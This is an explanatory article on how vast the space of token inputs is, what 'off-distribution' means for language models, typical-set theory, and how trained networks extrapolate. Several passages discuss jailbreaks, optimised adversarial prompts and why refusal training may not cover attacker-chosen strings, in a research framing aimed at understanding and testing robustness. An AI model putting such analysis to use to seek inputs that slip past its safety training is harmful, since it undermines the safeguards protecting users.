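# The size of the token input space, latent-space geometry and the behaviour of language models off the training distribution

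## Tokens, activations and what counts as off the training distribution

A language model is a computer program that reads a sequence of text units and computes the probability that each unit in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train the model by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Nearly all the sequences a model can accept look nothing like its training text, and an attacker could send it any of them. Safety researchers therefore ask what a model does with such inputs, and whether tests on ordinary text give any assurance about them.

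### One prompt, from text to prediction

A fixed procedure called a tokeniser cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Common English words mostly get one token each, so "The cat sat on the" becomes five tokens, while a rare word is split into several. A model's vocabulary size, V, is the number of different tokens it can take as input, usually between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand. Any sequence of tokens is a token string, even a meaningless one such as "Tuesday }} the sat of".

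The model looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, worked with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta in which each of these vectors has 4,096 entries. The five vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions in the prompt to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. If x is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, then

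x_new = x + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token position and layer is an activation. By the later layers, the activation at the final "the" depends on the whole prompt.

Finally, the model compares the last activation with one learned vector per vocabulary token, which gives V scores s₁, …, s_V. These are converted to probabilities p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). "Mat" and "floor" should have high probabilities. To write text, the surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the string and runs the model again.

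The additions and multiplications in this procedure work for every token string, whether or not it makes sense, and the resulting probabilities always sum to one. A model therefore has some definite behaviour on every string, but it is an open question how far anyone can predict that behaviour without running the model.

A layer's latent space is the set of all possible activation vectors at that layer, and a direction is a vector in that space along which an activation can move. Much research assumes that models encode recognisable concepts as directions. It often also assumes that real data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth lower-dimensional surface inside the larger space, as the ground is a surface inside three-dimensional space. A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to examine activations. It approximates an activation x as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a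 large learned set. Suresh and colleagues write it as z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, z holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared error plus a penalty on total feature strength. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one token. Their autoencoder for Llama had 65,536 features to describe activations of 4,096 numbers each.

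### Two rounds of training

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of collected text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what post-training taught it to refuse.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which used far less data in post-training than in pre-training. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model started with about 2.27 million example prompts with responses to imitate, followed by 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts, in which the model generates answers and a checker scores them. *Operationalising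 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pre-training figure.

The range of inputs narrows too. The examples for imitation cover chat and instruction-following, mathematics, coding, safety, multilingual text and a small remainder. The largest single source has about 753,000 mathematics examples, but it repeats each problem sixteen times with different solutions, so it contains roughly 47,000 distinct problems. The safety sources supply about 90,000 examples, four per cent of the total, and the reinforcement-learning stage has no safety category at all. The range narrows partly because a person or another model must supply a response, or a way to score one, for each post-training example, whereas pre-training text needs no labels. The Olmo team also deliberately removed or thinned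 out topics it considered irrelevant, such as requests to generate images.

Post-training examples also share a chat template, whose marker tokens show whose turn it is. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) uses this template to recover fine-tuning data from the earlier OLMo 2. It gives the model only the markers that open a user's turn and lets it generate from there.

A model therefore has at least two training distributions, meaning the probability distributions of the text in each round of training. These overlap. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, put instructions and worked reasoning into an intermediate stage of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for post-training. But a Latin parish register or a page of a telephone directory may be ordinary in pre-training and have no counterpart in post-training.

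### The argument in four steps

The case for alarm about unusual inputs usually runs as follows.

1. Nearly all possible token strings are unlike the model's training text.
2. Training fixes a model's behaviour only where there was data.
3. An attacker chooses the string.
4. Tests on ordinary text therefore do not predict behaviour under attack.

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) observed that inputs crafted to fool a network commonly lie in regions of negligible probability. Such inputs rarely arise by chance, but attackers can search for them efficiently. The paper, *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, was written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and is mainly about computer vision.

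Counting shows that nearly all possible token strings are off the training distribution, by a margin so large that nobody seriously disputes it. But the count alone doesn't show that these strings cause harm, since the model might answer them all with harmless nonsense.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that training fixes behaviour only where there was data. The evidence consists of theorems about networks away from their data, measurements and alterations of activations, and observations of how models respond to odd inputs. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls it obviously impossible for a model to generalise to test data that bear no resemblance at all to its training data. That is hard to dispute, but "no resemblance at all" is a demanding condition. Even a random token string consists of tokens from the same vocabulary, and the same learned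 weights process it. The word "fixes" is also ambiguous. The data may leave behaviour on a string open while the network's architecture and the training procedure still determine it, perhaps in an orderly way.

The claim about the attacker depends on what an attacker can send and what a search can find. Experiments of this kind search for token strings that make a model produce a chosen output, called optimised prompts. Saying that the attacker "chooses the string" can overstate the attacker's freedom, since a chat service normally adds its own template markers and instructions around the user's text.

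The conclusion depends on the difference between an average and a worst case. Testing estimates the average harm a model does on inputs drawn from the ordinary distribution, while security concerns the greatest harm it does on any possible input. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that samples suffice to estimate the average, but a naive computation of the maximum requires searching the whole input space, which can take computation exponential in the input's dimension. A model with low average risk can still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input. Average performance on familiar data is also only loosely related to average performance on shifted data. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the relation can be linear, piecewise linear or V-shaped, depending on the task, the model's scale and its training.

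Tests on ordinary text could fail to predict behaviour under attack even if the first two claims were false, because one harmful string in fluent English is enough if an attacker can find it. Refuting those claims would therefore not refute the conclusion. Statistical estimates of rare outputs and trials of defences provide direct evidence about the conclusion, whether or not the premises are true.

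### Why the training distribution has no clear edge

The first two claims both depend on what it means to be unlike the training data, which is hard to define for language models. A photograph of a cat is plainly a new kind of input for a classifier trained to tell dog breeds apart. An example from a forum discussion shows why the same test doesn't work for text. A language model was told that a "fnurzle" is a pink, round, noisy, corrugated, sparkly glass object 2.5 inches across, and was asked what happens if someone drops one in a living room. Almost certainly, no training document contains that string, and adding more adjectives would make a match even less likely. The model answered that the fnurzle would likely shatter, perhaps with some noise, and scatter its pieces.

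New strings are normal in language, so a string's absence from the training data doesn't by itself put it off the training distribution. According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), research on detecting off-distribution inputs to these models is lacking because the training corpora are so large that it is difficult to say precisely what data went unused. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also describes the boundary of the training distribution as blurry for models trained on text from across the web.

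Researchers often assume that their test data differ from the training data without checking. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on how language systems generalise. They distinguished pre-training, fine-tuning and test data, and recorded which of these distributions each experiment's shift was between. In a sizeable and growing share of the experiments, the shift was claimed but not verified, which they call an "assumed shift". They suspect this is because training corpora are increasingly large and many are not open to outsiders.

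Even with full access to the training data, it would be hard to say which inputs are off the distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) test a classifier of small photographs. As they brighten the test images in three steps, its accuracy falls from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. It is not obvious at which step the images leave the training distribution. Citing earlier work on high-dimensional data, they add that even ordinary test images are not weighted averages of training images, so only the training examples are unambiguously inside the distribution.

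In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the distribution that "out-of-distribution" refers to depends on the application. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the usual definition, which requires only that two distributions differ. They argue that it may lead people to think they have made progress on all unfamiliar data when they have made it only in limited cases.

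### Five senses of "off-distribution"

In discussions of language models the term covers at least five different properties.

A string is *unseen* if it does not appear in the training data, which anyone with the corpus could check with a text search. The fnurzle question is off-distribution in this sense, but so is nearly every long email, and knowing that a string is unseen barely helps predict how a model will respond to it.

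A string may be *improbable*, which is usually measured by its perplexity under the model. A token to which the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a token with probability one eighth carries three bits. Perplexity is two to the power of the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the tokens were on average as surprising as a choice among eight equally likely options, and higher values mean less expected text.

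A test for low probability misses inputs that are unusual because they are too predictable. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable sequence of a thousand flips is all heads. Its average surprise is only 0.15 bits per flip, yet its probability is around 10⁻⁴⁶. The sequences that typically occur contain about 900 heads and have an average surprise close to 0.47 bits per flip, the entropy of the coin. They form the typical set, which consists of the long strings whose average surprise is close to the entropy of their source and which together hold nearly all the probability. A page that repeats one word a thousand times may be too predictable to belong to the typical set of English. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) makes the related point that low probability is a reasonable test for an outlier but a poor test of whether an input came from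 some other distribution, because that distribution may consist of points that are not outliers. For language, nobody has the true probabilities, so researchers use a model's estimates, and far from the training data those estimates are part of the behaviour in doubt.

A string may fall *outside the post-training distribution* even if it is common in pre-training data. Suresh and colleagues suggest this is true of jailbreaks, because pre-training covers their subject matter but safety training may under-represent them. Whether it does depends on the model. For example, the Olmo 3 team's post-training data included about 41,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, the public dataset from which Suresh and colleagues took their jailbreaks.

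A string may be *unusually represented*, meaning that it produces unusual activations in the model. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. They then gave it stories with typos, which they knew would be unlike its training data. When every word had a typo, it took nearly 30 per cent more autoencoder features to describe the model's activations in one middle layer.

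They also combined reconstruction error and a count of active features into a single score, giving more weight to features that rarely fire. Among stories with typos in a fifth of the words, this score had almost no correlation (absolute value below 0.09) with two established measures, one based on entropy and the other on an activation's distance from the bulk of the data. All those stories had the same rate of typos, so the comparison covers a narrow range. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat "unusually represented" as one property, let alone as the same property as "improbable".

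A kind of input that was absent from training may not produce unusual activations, either. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently misclassify an aeroplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.

Finally, some writers call an input off-distribution when the model fails on it. Guérin and colleagues consider a definition of this sort, in which a set of images is off-distribution if the network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold. This definition is unambiguous once the threshold is chosen, but it makes the claim that "models fail off-distribution" true by definition. The number of strange strings then no longer supports the argument above, because only running the model on a string would show whether it is off-distribution. If the argument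 looks strong under this definition, the term has usually changed meaning partway through, so that the strings counted are unseen or improbable but the conclusion is about strings that cause failure.

Guérin and colleagues recommend distinguishing a network's training distribution from its scope, which they define as the set of inputs it gets right. Networks get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. In their experiments, with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two kinds of network, very good scores at spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety. Language models can also fail on familiar kinds of input. Typos are common on the web, so Llama 3.1 8B's pre-training data must have included many of them. Yet Suresh and colleagues found that its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice examination fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent when one in twenty words in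 the questions contained a typo.

"Failure" is not well defined for most token strings, because they are gibberish and have no correct continuation. The kind of failure relevant to the argument must be narrower, such as output that post-training was meant to prevent.

A measurement can also be circular. Suresh and colleagues chose a hundred features of Llama 3.1 8B for their correlation with jailbreak success. They report that successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features on average, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones, and take this as a sign that successful jailbreaks are off-distribution. But choosing the features that way made some gap inevitable. Their finding that successful jailbreaks also activate more features overall is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on that choice.

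### A proposal for sorting unusual inputs

In a forum comment titled *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, Maxime Riché proposed sorting off-distribution inputs by what a model can still extract from them. The proposal is a set of conjectures, and he cites a publication to support only one of them.

- If an input yields no usable information, the model may drift towards a baseline response, having learned to ignore uninformative data. This is the conjecture with a publication behind it.
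- If the model extracts familiar features at extreme values, it may go on behaving as it does at the border of its training data.
- If each feature is familiar but the combination is new, the model may blend the behaviours it learned for the nearest familiar cases.
- Some inputs in any of these groups may break the habits just described. Riché expects people to find them by adversarial search, or by moving very far from the data.
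- If an input is unlike the fine-tuning data but ordinary for pre-training, the model may drop what fine-tuning taught it and fall back on what it learned before. Riché puts jailbreaks here.

The fnurzle is an example of familiar features in a new combination. The group of habit-breaking inputs has the same flaw as the failing sense, because we can only tell that an input belongs to it by watching the model's behaviour break down. Experiments could contradict the other conjectures, which predict fairly orderly behaviour. If they are right, missing data would not by itself make a model unpredictable, and the danger would come mainly from inputs that someone has searched for and inputs that slip past post-training.

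## Counting the possible inputs

Arithmetic is enough to show that nearly all token strings are unlike training text. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A string of 20 tokens is about as long as an ordinary sentence, and there are 50,257²⁰ such strings, or about 10⁹⁴.

Very few of the possible inputs look like normal text. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 20, which in effect means 20 equally likely options per token. There are then roughly 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, typical strings of 20 tokens, which is about one in 10⁶⁸ of all strings of that length.

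Nearly all the typical strings are unseen too. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the training data of Llama-3-70B, a large open model from Meta, as 15 trillion tokens. A corpus of that size has at most 1.5 × 10¹³ windows of 20 consecutive tokens. Even if every window were typical and no two were alike, the corpus would contain only about one in seven trillion of the typical strings. (Llama 3 has a larger vocabulary than GPT-2, with 128,256 tokens. Using that figure would raise the total to 10¹⁰² and widen the gap.)

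For strings of n tokens from a source with an entropy of H bits per token, the general formula is

typical share ≈ 2^(nH) / V^n = 2^(−n(log₂V − H)).

Each added token therefore divides the share of sequences that are typical by 2^(log₂V − H), which is the vocabulary size divided by the perplexity. In the example, this is 50,257 / 20, or about 2,500.

| Length in tokens | All strings | Typical strings | Typical share | Most of the typical strings that 15 trillion tokens could contain |
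|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10⁶ | one in 10¹⁷ | all |
| 10 | 10⁴⁷ | 10¹³ | one in 10³⁴ | all |
| 20 | 10⁹⁴ | 10²⁶ | one in 10⁶⁸ | one in 7 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 10⁴⁷⁰ | 10¹³⁰ | one in 10³⁴⁰ | one in 10¹¹⁷ |

Typical strings are a tiny share of all strings even at a high perplexity. With a thousand plausible options at every position, only one string in 10³⁴ would be typical. The claim that most typical strings are unseen is more sensitive to the perplexity. At a perplexity of 5, there would be about 10¹⁴ typical strings of 20 tokens, only six times the number of windows in the corpus. For strings a few tokens longer, the gap would be large again.

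The total of 10⁹⁴ also overstates how many token strings a user can send through a text box. Many token strings spell out the same text, but the tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, so a model that is reached only through text never receives the others. Models can often handle these unfamiliar splits when they do receive them. Even if only one string in a billion could be sent as text, 10⁸⁵ would remain.

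### How much ordinary text is new

In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured how much ordinary text does not appear in a real training corpus. They built a search index for the Pile, an open corpus of 334 billion tokens, and looked up runs of tokens from 500 Reddit documents and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection ended. The Pile did not contain 5 per cent of the two-token runs, 98 per cent of the ten-token runs and, to the nearest per cent, all of the hundred-token runs. On average, the longest run ending at a given position in these documents that also occurred in the Pile was under five tokens long.

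A perplexity of 20 gives about 10¹³ typical strings of ten tokens, and the Pile could contain at most three per cent of them. This crude limit is close to the measured two per cent, but partly by luck, since 20 was only an illustrative value.

Merrill and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't rely on typical strings. Suppose that no next token has a probability above some q < 1. A new string of n tokens then matches any particular string in the corpus with probability at most qⁿ. A corpus of |C| tokens contains at most |C| strings of that length, so the new string is absent from it with probability at least 1 − |C|qⁿ. Real text breaks this assumption because some tokens are nearly certain, such as the last piece of a long word. Merrill and colleagues therefore assume that nine tokens in ten have an entropy of at least 1.8 bits, which they admit may be a strong assumption. Under this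 assumption, nearly all runs of 23 tokens or more should be new.

The Pile's held-out documents do not fit this prediction. A quarter of them share a 50-token run with the training text, and 2.4 per cent appear in it whole. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to duplicated documents. Licences and standard pieces of code also recur word for word. For example, one 64-token passage of the Apache software licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The prediction fails because the count assumes that every string is newly written, when people copy a good deal of text.

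Language models also write new strings. In text generated by Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile, 93 per cent of ten-token sequences were absent from its training data. An earlier study of smaller models, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), found that generated sequences of more than six words were almost always new.

For runs of more than ten tokens, Pythia's average loss on the last token was about half as large if the run had occurred in the training data. Some of that gap may be because repeated passages are easier to predict, whether or not the model has seen them.

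### Strings close to an ordinary prompt

Most of the 10⁹⁴ strings are jumbles of unrelated tokens, but many differ only slightly from something a person would type. Changing one token of a 20-token prompt gives 20 × 50,256 neighbours, or about one million. Changing two tokens gives 190 × 50,256², or about 5 × 10¹¹, because there are 190 ways to choose the two positions.

A system that ran a thousand prompts a second could try all the one-token changes in 17 minutes, but the two-token changes would take 15 years. Changing three tokens gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ strings, roughly ten thousand times the number of windows in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical even for two- or three-token changes to a single prompt.

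Most of these neighbours are not fluent English. If about 20 different tokens would fit naturally at each position, only about 400 of the million one-token changes would read well. The others are improbable and almost certainly unseen in training, but they share 19 of their 20 tokens with an ordinary sentence, and a person would often still understand them.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how ungrammatical strings arise. A writer starts with a message and sometimes makes errors in expressing it. Each further error multiplies the probability of the resulting string by ε/K, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors possible at that step. "A moon emerge" most likely stands for "A moon emerges", because producing it from "The moon emerges" would take an extra error.

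Suppose, for example, that K, the number of possible one-token changes, is a million and ε is one in a hundred. Each additional error then makes a particular string a hundred million times less probable, so a string can be extremely improbable while its meaning remains obvious. Real errors are less evenly spread, since a misspelling is far more common than a random symbol.

### The typical set of a language model

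The figure of 10²⁶ assumes that nearly all the probability belongs to strings with about the same average surprise per token. A standard theorem, the asymptotic equipartition property, guarantees this for long sequences of independent coin flips. Words in a text are far from independent, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves a version for text that a language model generates.

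At step n the model has a probability distribution pₙ for the next token, and the software picks a token yₙ from it. The surprise of that token is −log₂ pₙ(yₙ). The entropy H(pₙ) is the surprise one should expect before the token is picked. Over a text of N tokens, the two averages are

l = −(1/N) Σ log₂ pₙ(yₙ) and h = (1/N) Σ H(pₙ).

The theorem states that, as N grows, the probability that l and h differ by more than any fixed amount falls to zero. The proof assumes that every token the software might pick has a probability above some fixed floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰. It doesn't assume that tokens are independent or that the statistics of the text stay the same throughout.

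The proof uses the difference between the actual and the expected surprise at each step. This difference averages zero whatever came before, so the differences at separate steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. The floor on probabilities keeps each surprise below some limit L, so the variance of the sum is at most NL². Dividing the sum by N gives l − h and divides the variance by N², so the variance of l − h is at most L²/N. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a small variance is far from its mean, then gives the result.

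Mudireddy and colleagues call a string typical for a model if l is close to h. This differs from the textbook definition because h depends on the string. A text that repeats itself until the next token is nearly certain has a low h and a low l, so it can count as typical. They report that the result held even for very long texts generated by their models, which could be repetitive and ungrammatical.

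They also argue that typical strings are a vanishing share of all grammatical strings. This is a stronger claim than the worked example, which compared typical strings with all possible token strings. The argument also assumes what they call an entropy gap, meaning that h is at least some fixed Δh below h_max, where 2^(n·h_max) is the number of grammatical strings of length n. Each typical string then has a probability above roughly 2^(−n(h_max − Δh)). Since probabilities cannot add up to more than one, there are at most about 2^(n(h_max − Δh)) typical strings, or a share of about 2^(−nΔh) of the grammatical strings.

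They describe the assumption as requiring only that a model gives some sentences more probability than others. The assumption as written is stronger, because the gap must exist along every sufficiently long string, including strings on which the model's predictions are close to random.

To check the theorem, they generated texts of 512 tokens with GPT-2 and of 1,024 and 10,240 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, choosing each token from the 100 most probable. In all the examples they show, l stayed within two standard deviations of h. They ran a few hundred experiments and published a selection, including a series with consecutive random seeds to show that they had not picked favourable cases.

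The theorem concerns the limit of long texts, so it guarantees little at 20 tokens. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, L is about 33 bits, and the proof's upper bound on the probability that l and h differ by more than one bit is 55. This is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. The bound falls to five per cent at about 22,000 tokens.

The bound is very loose, and real texts settle much sooner. But if the surprise of a token has a standard deviation of 3 bits, the total surprise of a 20-token string has a standard deviation of about 13 bits, so strings one standard deviation apart differ in probability by a factor of about ten thousand. The figure of 10²⁶ could easily be wrong by several powers of ten. This hardly affects the comparison with 10⁹⁴, but it is a reason not to treat the typical set as having a sharp boundary at this length.

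The entropy may not be constant either. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that entropy per step is stable over human text but rises as a model generates more text. On two of the datasets, it rose about as fast for larger models as for smaller ones. Using a single perplexity for all lengths is therefore a simplification. Mudireddy and colleagues' theorem allows for this drift because h is an average over the given text.

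Human prose can lie outside a model's typical set. When Mudireddy and colleagues ran a recent article from *Harper's Magazine* through Llama 3.1 8B, l was several standard deviations above h. Part of this gap may come from their method, because they computed the entropies from only the top hundred or so tokens at each step but counted the surprise of tokens outside that group. For excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, l was below h. The average entropy for *Alice* was only 0.11 bits per token, which they take as a sign that the model had memorised the passage.

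By this test, a competent magazine article is too surprising to count as typical, and a famous novel is too predictable. Neither is strange in a way that matters for safety, and filters based on perplexity face the same problem.

### Probability given to ill-formed strings

The typical set holds nearly all the probability, but the strings outside it are so numerous that a model can give them the wrong probabilities with almost no effect on its test scores. Suppose a model shifts one per cent of its probability for 20-token strings from ordinary text and spreads it evenly over gibberish. Each gibberish string receives about 10⁻⁹⁶, and the model's loss on ordinary text rises by less than a thousandth of a bit per token.

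*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) raises a similar concern about valid but unlikely text, such as the same sentence written twice in a row. A model can have a low average error and still assign inaccurate probabilities to strings that almost never occur.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested this directly by building a language whose probabilities they knew. They trained a model of GPT-2's medium size on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated that model as the source language. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it, and measured for each test string

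error = log p_model − log p_source.

A negative error means that the new model underrates the string.

The new models gave most of the 500,000 fresh sentences from the source too low a probability, and the underestimation was worse for rare sentences. The medium-sized model learned the probabilities of its own training sentences almost perfectly after about five passes through the data, but the error on fresh sentences remained. Training on 30 million sentences instead lowered the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off. LeBrun and colleagues also checked whether the errors in longer sentences were just small errors at each token adding up, and found that they were worse than that would predict.

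Since probabilities sum to one, the models had to assign the missing probability to other strings, and they did not overestimate the probability of common sentences. To test less likely strings, LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or substituted tokens in the test sentences, up to 30 times each, and scored the 15 million results. The model's estimates were about right after a few changes, but it increasingly overestimated the strings' probability as the changes accumulated. It also overestimated the probability of strings of randomly chosen tokens. LeBrun and colleagues concluded that language models tend to spread probability too evenly across the space of possible strings.

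These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models had at most several hundred million parameters and had seen very little text by current standards. The source was also the same kind of model as most of those tested. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that the source probably had less structure than a natural language, though less structured sources were easier to learn in their experiments.

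Later studies have tested larger models on natural language, where the true probabilities are unknown. They can therefore only compare the probabilities that models give to different kinds of sentence, not measure overrating or underrating directly.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaces words in grammatical test sentences with rarer ones. In every base model tested, the probability per word fell steadily as the words got rarer. It would fall in a perfect model too, because rare words occur less often, so the result doesn't show whether models assign these sentences too little probability.

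Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. When two sentences differed only slightly, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. When all the sentences were pooled, probability separated the two groups poorly, with no score above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares ordinary sentences with rarer, ungrammatical and odd ones in eight models and reaches the conclusion in its title.

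Hu and colleagues argue that we should expect even a good model's probabilities to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, because a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

One of the scores tested measures how much more probable a string is under the language model than under uniformly random choices from the vocabulary. For a typical string in the worked example, this ratio is about 10⁶⁸. Yet the score did no better than the others at picking out grammatical sentences. It can be enormous for ungrammatical sentences too, since they also look nothing like random tokens. The count of possible inputs is therefore excellent for telling language from noise, but helps very little with the errors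 and oddities in strings that people might actually send.

### What the size of the space leaves open

These numbers do not determine what a model writes in response. A program that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" is predictable on all 10⁹⁴ strings, although nearly all of them are unseen, improbable and meaningless.

If a table held an independent random answer for every string, we could test a billion entries and learn nothing about the next one. A language model is far too small to be such a table. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each can store about 10¹¹ bits, whereas a table with one arbitrary yes or no for every 20-token string would need 10⁹⁴. The model must therefore compute its responses to nearly all strings using rules that many strings share.

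A system can apply the same rules to every input and still produce results that are impossible to predict in practice. A cryptographic hash function, for example, is a short program that turns any text into a random-looking number, and nobody knows how to predict that number without running the program. So neither a compact description nor a huge input space is enough to tell us whether a system's behaviour will be orderly.

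The number of possible inputs also doesn't determine how many of them cause harm, and it would be the same if none did. If only one string in 10³⁰ made a model produce something dangerous, random testing would almost certainly never find one, but there would still be 10⁶⁴ of them for an attacker to find. Whether a search can find harmful strings depends on how they are arranged and on what guides the search, neither of which can be learned by counting.

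The number of possible inputs rules out exhaustive testing. The same is true of far simpler devices, such as a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. It has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and nobody has tested more than a tiny fraction of them. People trust it on the rest because they know how it adds. A trained network has no comparable blueprint, so any confidence about its behaviour on untested strings has to come from evidence about how training affects its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

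## Theory of how trained networks behave away from their data

Most of the theory about networks on unfamiliar inputs was developed for image classifiers. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, which can change by tiny amounts, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Nearly all current language models are transformers, built from the attention and feed-forward layers described above, and their inputs are tokens. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change a token by one per cent, because each token's embedding is one of the V vectors in a fixed table. Most transformers also use normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward layer. Any of these differences can stop a theorem about image classifiers from applying to language models.

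### New inputs and the convex hull

People often think of a trained network as reliable between its training examples and unreliable beyond them. "Between" usually means inside the convex hull of the examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that almost no new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data when the data have more than about a hundred dimensions. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier points tends to one if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to zero if N is below it. This threshold is about 10¹³ points for d = 100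 and about 10⁶¹³ for d = 4,096, the length of an activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers also tested images, because real data don't fill a ball evenly. They used a random selection of the 512 numbers that a trained classifier computes for each image. With ten numbers per image, at least 90 per cent of test images lay in the hull of the training images. With thirty, the share was 14 per cent for handwritten digits and one per cent or less for two sets of photographs. Lying on a low-dimensional manifold doesn't by itself make new data more likely to fall in the hull, because even a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains all the data.

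Classifiers correctly label most test images that lie outside the convex hull of their training data, so lying outside the hull cannot by itself explain failure. How far outside an input lies may matter more. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

A token string is outside the convex hull of the training strings exactly when it is unseen. We can write each token as a list of V numbers, all zero except for a single 1, and a string of n tokens as n such lists joined together. Every string of that length is then the same distance from the origin, and a point on a sphere is never a weighted average of other points on the same sphere, so every unseen string lies outside the hull.

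*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain classes of smooth functions of many variables, an approximation can stay accurate outside the region it was fitted on. In one dimension, this stability forces the error to shrink much more slowly as the approximation grows. In infinitely many dimensions, the error already shrinks at the slower kind of rate, so little is lost. The guarantee requires knowing in advance how strongly the function depends on each variable, which nobody knows for a language model. The theorem is also not about trained transformers.

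### Confident errors and constant guesses

One well-known result predicts that a network will be extremely confident on inputs unlike its training data, while another, equally well known, seems to contradict it by predicting that the network will fall back on a cautious default.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the result in its title for networks whose only non-linear steps are ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, or similar functions. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region its scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

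Now multiply an input x by a growing number t. The input moves along a straight line, and beyond some point it stays in one region for good. The score of class k there is

s_k(tx) = t(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x therefore pulls further and further ahead, and its probability tends to one. If two classes have v_k · x equal to 0.5 and 0.3, with no constants, the leading class has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2t)). This is 88 per cent at t = 10 and 99.995 per cent at t = 50. The theorem holds for almost every x, whatever the picture shows, as long as no region gives two classes the same v_k.

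Trained networks make systematic errors away from their data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the predictions of very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach linear functions along any direction from the origin. These networks fail at most non-linear tasks away from the data because their predictions continue in a straight line where the true function bends.

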